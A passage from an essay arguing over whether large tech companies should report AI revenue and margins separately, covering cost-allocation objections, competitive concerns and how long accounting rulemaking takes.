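AI is large enough to affect what these companies are worth. It probably accounts for most of their capital expenditure, and at Microsoft it brings in more revenue than many businesses that investors follow separately. Under the rules, whether filings show this depends on how a company organises itself internally, and investors have no say in that. Microsoft and Amazon have calculated AI revenue when they wanted to publish it, so they can hardly argue that it can't be done.

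The best objection is that AI profit depends on how a company divides shared costs. Suppose Larkfield has AI sales of $4 billion, direct AI costs of $2 billion and $1.5 billion of data-centre costs that AI shares with other services. If it divides the shared costs by floor space, 40% of them go to AI and the AI margin is 35%. If it divides them by electricity use, 80% go to AI and the margin is 20%. An auditor could approve either figure, and readers might trust it too much because it was audited. Companies would also have a reason to choose the method that showed the higher margin.

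This is much less of a problem for revenue, because a sale has a customer and a price. The company would still have to decide how to count bundles such as E7 and the databases that AI agents use, but it could publish its definition and apply it consistently.

Another objection is that competitors could use a published AI margin to decide where to cut prices, and large customers could use it to decide how hard to bargain. AWS's quarterly sales have grown about 29-fold since Amazon first published its profit, which is some evidence against this. But AWS might have grown even faster without the disclosure, and a margin on AI alone would reveal more than a margin on dozens of cloud services together. A revenue figure would reveal less than either margin.

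Extra accounting work would cost companies of this size little, but a new rule could take years to write. FASB began its segment project in 2017 and issued the resulting rule in November 2023. If an AI rule took as long, one begun now would arrive around 2033, after most of the servers the companies bought in 2026 had reached the end of their expected lives. The SEC could act sooner by extending its 2020 guidance to earnings calls and releases. Companies would still not have to publish an AI figure, but those that did would have to define it and explain any change.
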